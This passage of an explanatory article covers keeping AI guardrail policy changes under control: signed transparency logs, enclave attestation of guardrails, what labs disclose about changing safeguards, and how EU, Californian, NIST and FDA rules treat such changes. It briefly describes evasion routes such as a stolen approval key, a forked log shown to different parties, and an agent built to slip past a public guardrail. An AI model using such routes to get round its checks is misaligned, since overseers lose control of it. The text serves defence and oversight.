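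A guardrail team could require every policy approval to appear in such a log before the loader accepts it. If a thief used the safety team's key to approve a threshold of 0.9, the team could see the approval in the log and notice a signature it had not made. This works only if somebody watches the log. The operator could also show one version of the log to the loader and another to the safety team, so independent parties need to compare the top digests they received.

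The log can publish digests instead of the policies themselves to keep the policies private. But if the only unknown in a policy file is a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, an outsider could compute the digests of all 101 possible files and see which one matches the published digest. Adding a long random value to each file before computing its digest prevents this.

### Why a published prompt isn't proof

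A public log can show that someone approved a policy, but neither the log nor publishing the policy can show that any server uses it. After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, yet the sentence it blamed for the July incident never appeared in the published files. Publishing a prompt still lets outsiders compare it with the bot's behaviour and makes a false statement easier to expose later. But to show that the published text is running, a company needs evidence from the machine that produces the answers.

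Some processors can run a program in an isolated area called an enclave, compute a digest of the program when it starts, and sign a statement containing that digest. The signing key belongs to the hardware or cloud provider, so the company running the program can't forge the statement.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to show that an agent's answer went through a particular guardrail. The guardrail's code is public, but the agent can stay private. For each answer, the enclave signs a statement containing a digest of the guardrail program and a digest of the question and answer. A user checks the signature, checks that the program digest matches one computed from the public code, and confirms that the statement belongs to this exchange.

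The check detected all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code and all 200 attempts to alter the statement or the answer. Running in the enclave took about 34% longer on average, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one ($0.192 against $0.0104). The price may be affordable for payments but expensive for a free chatbot.

The researchers warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety. One guardrail they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds that the signed digest identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone must audit the source code and be able to rebuild the same program from it. The proof also relies on the hardware maker, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without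 Exposing the Model* (2026) points out, and on an up-to-date list of approved digests.

Guardrail policies load after the program starts, so the program's digest stays the same when the threshold changes from 0.7 to 0.9. The enclave can add other data to its signed statement, so the loader should include the current policy's digest in it. For a chatbot's prompt, the statement would have to cover the finished text or its approved template.

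### What AI labs disclose

The leading labs publish much more about how they decide to release a model than about how they change its safeguards afterwards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is an example of a release rule. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

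OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds more checkpoints before release. It divides a model's life into research, employee use, and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Neither EconoTimes nor 日本時事新聞 mentions a review for changing a safeguard on a model already released to the public.

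OpenAI's most detailed rules about change concern its own documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026), has a chapter on change management. OpenAI presents any material change to the framework to two boards or board committees and publishes a changelog within 30 days. It also updates its report on a model if it has reason to think that the grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Loosening a classifier could undermine those grounds, but someone at OpenAI would have to notice that it had.

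The framework doesn't specify who may change a deployed classifier's threshold, which tests must come first, or whether software would block an untested change. It does list multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased model weights. Companies rarely publish every internal procedure, so OpenAI may well have similar controls for its guardrails, but outsiders can't tell from this document.

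OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, from probes that read a model's internal activity to automated investigations and a human response. This monitoring is meant to catch models that behave badly. It might reveal the results of a faulty policy update, but it doesn't replace comparing the running policy with the approved one. For example, a refund agent that pays a fraudster because somebody changed the threshold may be following its instructions perfectly.

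日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. Such disclosures help outsiders learn about serious failures, but they don't show how many policy updates were made or how many skipped a check.

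Anthropic has disclosed more about changes to one product, Claude Code. It promised to run broad evaluations on every change to the product's prompt after release, but the promise followed a quality problem and covers only that prompt. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable models in May 2025, it listed "enhanced change management protocols" among the protections for model weights. The announcement didn't describe the protocols or say they applied to safety classifiers.

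The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also mainly about release. Before making a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities generally available, the company reviews a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. The framework allows for later changes to the safeguards but doesn't specify a test that each change must pass or a technical control that would stop untested changes.

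Independent assessors could check what the documents leave out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. An assessor with such access could pick 50 recent policy updates at random, request the approval and test results for each, and compare these records with what the servers loaded. If none of the 50 had skipped a check, the rate of bypasses would probably be below 6%, by the 3/*n* rule described earlier.

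### What laws and standards require

Most current rules require a company to assess risks and document its decisions. Few require software that refuses an unapproved change.

| Rule | What it asks for | Does it require a technical gate? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No |
| EU code of practice for those models | Keep safeguards adequate and the model report current | No, but some assessments must come before a change |
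| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Written procedures for managing modifications, automatic logs | Only for logging |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Only if the company's framework includes one |
| NIST's basic change control | Review, approve and record changes | No |
| NIST's automated change control | Block changes until the required people approve | Yes |
| FDA's predetermined change control plans | Follow tests and update procedures agreed in advance | No |

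The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the existing risk assessment, it has to finish a new assessment and update its report before it makes the change available in the EU. This is the closest the code comes to a gate. It is less clear whether moving the threshold of a separate classifier counts as a change to the model. The company also decides whether the old assessment still holds, so an engineer who thinks an edit is minor might never start the process.

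The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties that apply to these uses. The logging duty requires the system itself to be able to record events automatically. But a log can accurately record an unapproved policy without stopping it.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, lets companies design most of their own practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting developers to choose and disclose their practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Similar laws followed in New York and Illinois.

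California's law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab's framework said that no guardrail could change without signed test results, the state could enforce that promise. The threat of enforcement also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A refund filter with the wrong threshold would fall far short of that definition, as would most mistakes in a chatbot's prompt.

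NIST, the US standards agency, has the most specific rules. Its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is mandatory for most federal systems and voluntary for private companies. The basic control, CM-3, requires an organisation to review proposed changes, record its decisions and keep the records. For systems where a failure would do the most damage, the enhancement CM-3(1) requires automated mechanisms that block a change until the designated people have approved it. Another control, SI-7, calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes, as the audit of the 400 servers does.

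Even the stricter NIST control has a gap, because the organisation decides which types of change it covers. If the organisation lists software releases but leaves out system prompts, an engineer can edit a prompt without approval and still comply. A change can also be approved without being tested for safety. A second enhancement, CM-3(2), requires testing before a change is final, but the organisation has to choose tests that would detect an unsafe guardrail.

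None of these rules was written specifically for guardrail updates, and a more suitable standard may take time. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. It plans to work with the industry to develop better ones but isn't seeking to make them mandatory.

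The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a useful model for allowing frequent updates within limits set in advance. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan when applying to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests and procedures for making them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. If a change fails the agreed tests or goes beyond the plan, the maker can't rely on the plan to release it.

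The refund team could write a similar plan. It might allow the threshold to move between 0.6 and 0.8 if the update passes tests with at least 300 attacks that score in the affected range. It would also specify a gradual rollout and the level of fraud at which the team must reverse the change. The team could then move the threshold from 0.7 to 0.75 as soon as the tests passed, but moving it to 0.9 would need a new decision from the safety team.

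The FDA reviews the plan but doesn't require the device to reject an update that breaks it. A maker that ignored its own tests could face legal action, but the device might still load the update. The refund team can prevent this by building the permitted range and the list of required tests into the loader, so that an update outside the plan needs separate signatures before any server will accept it.
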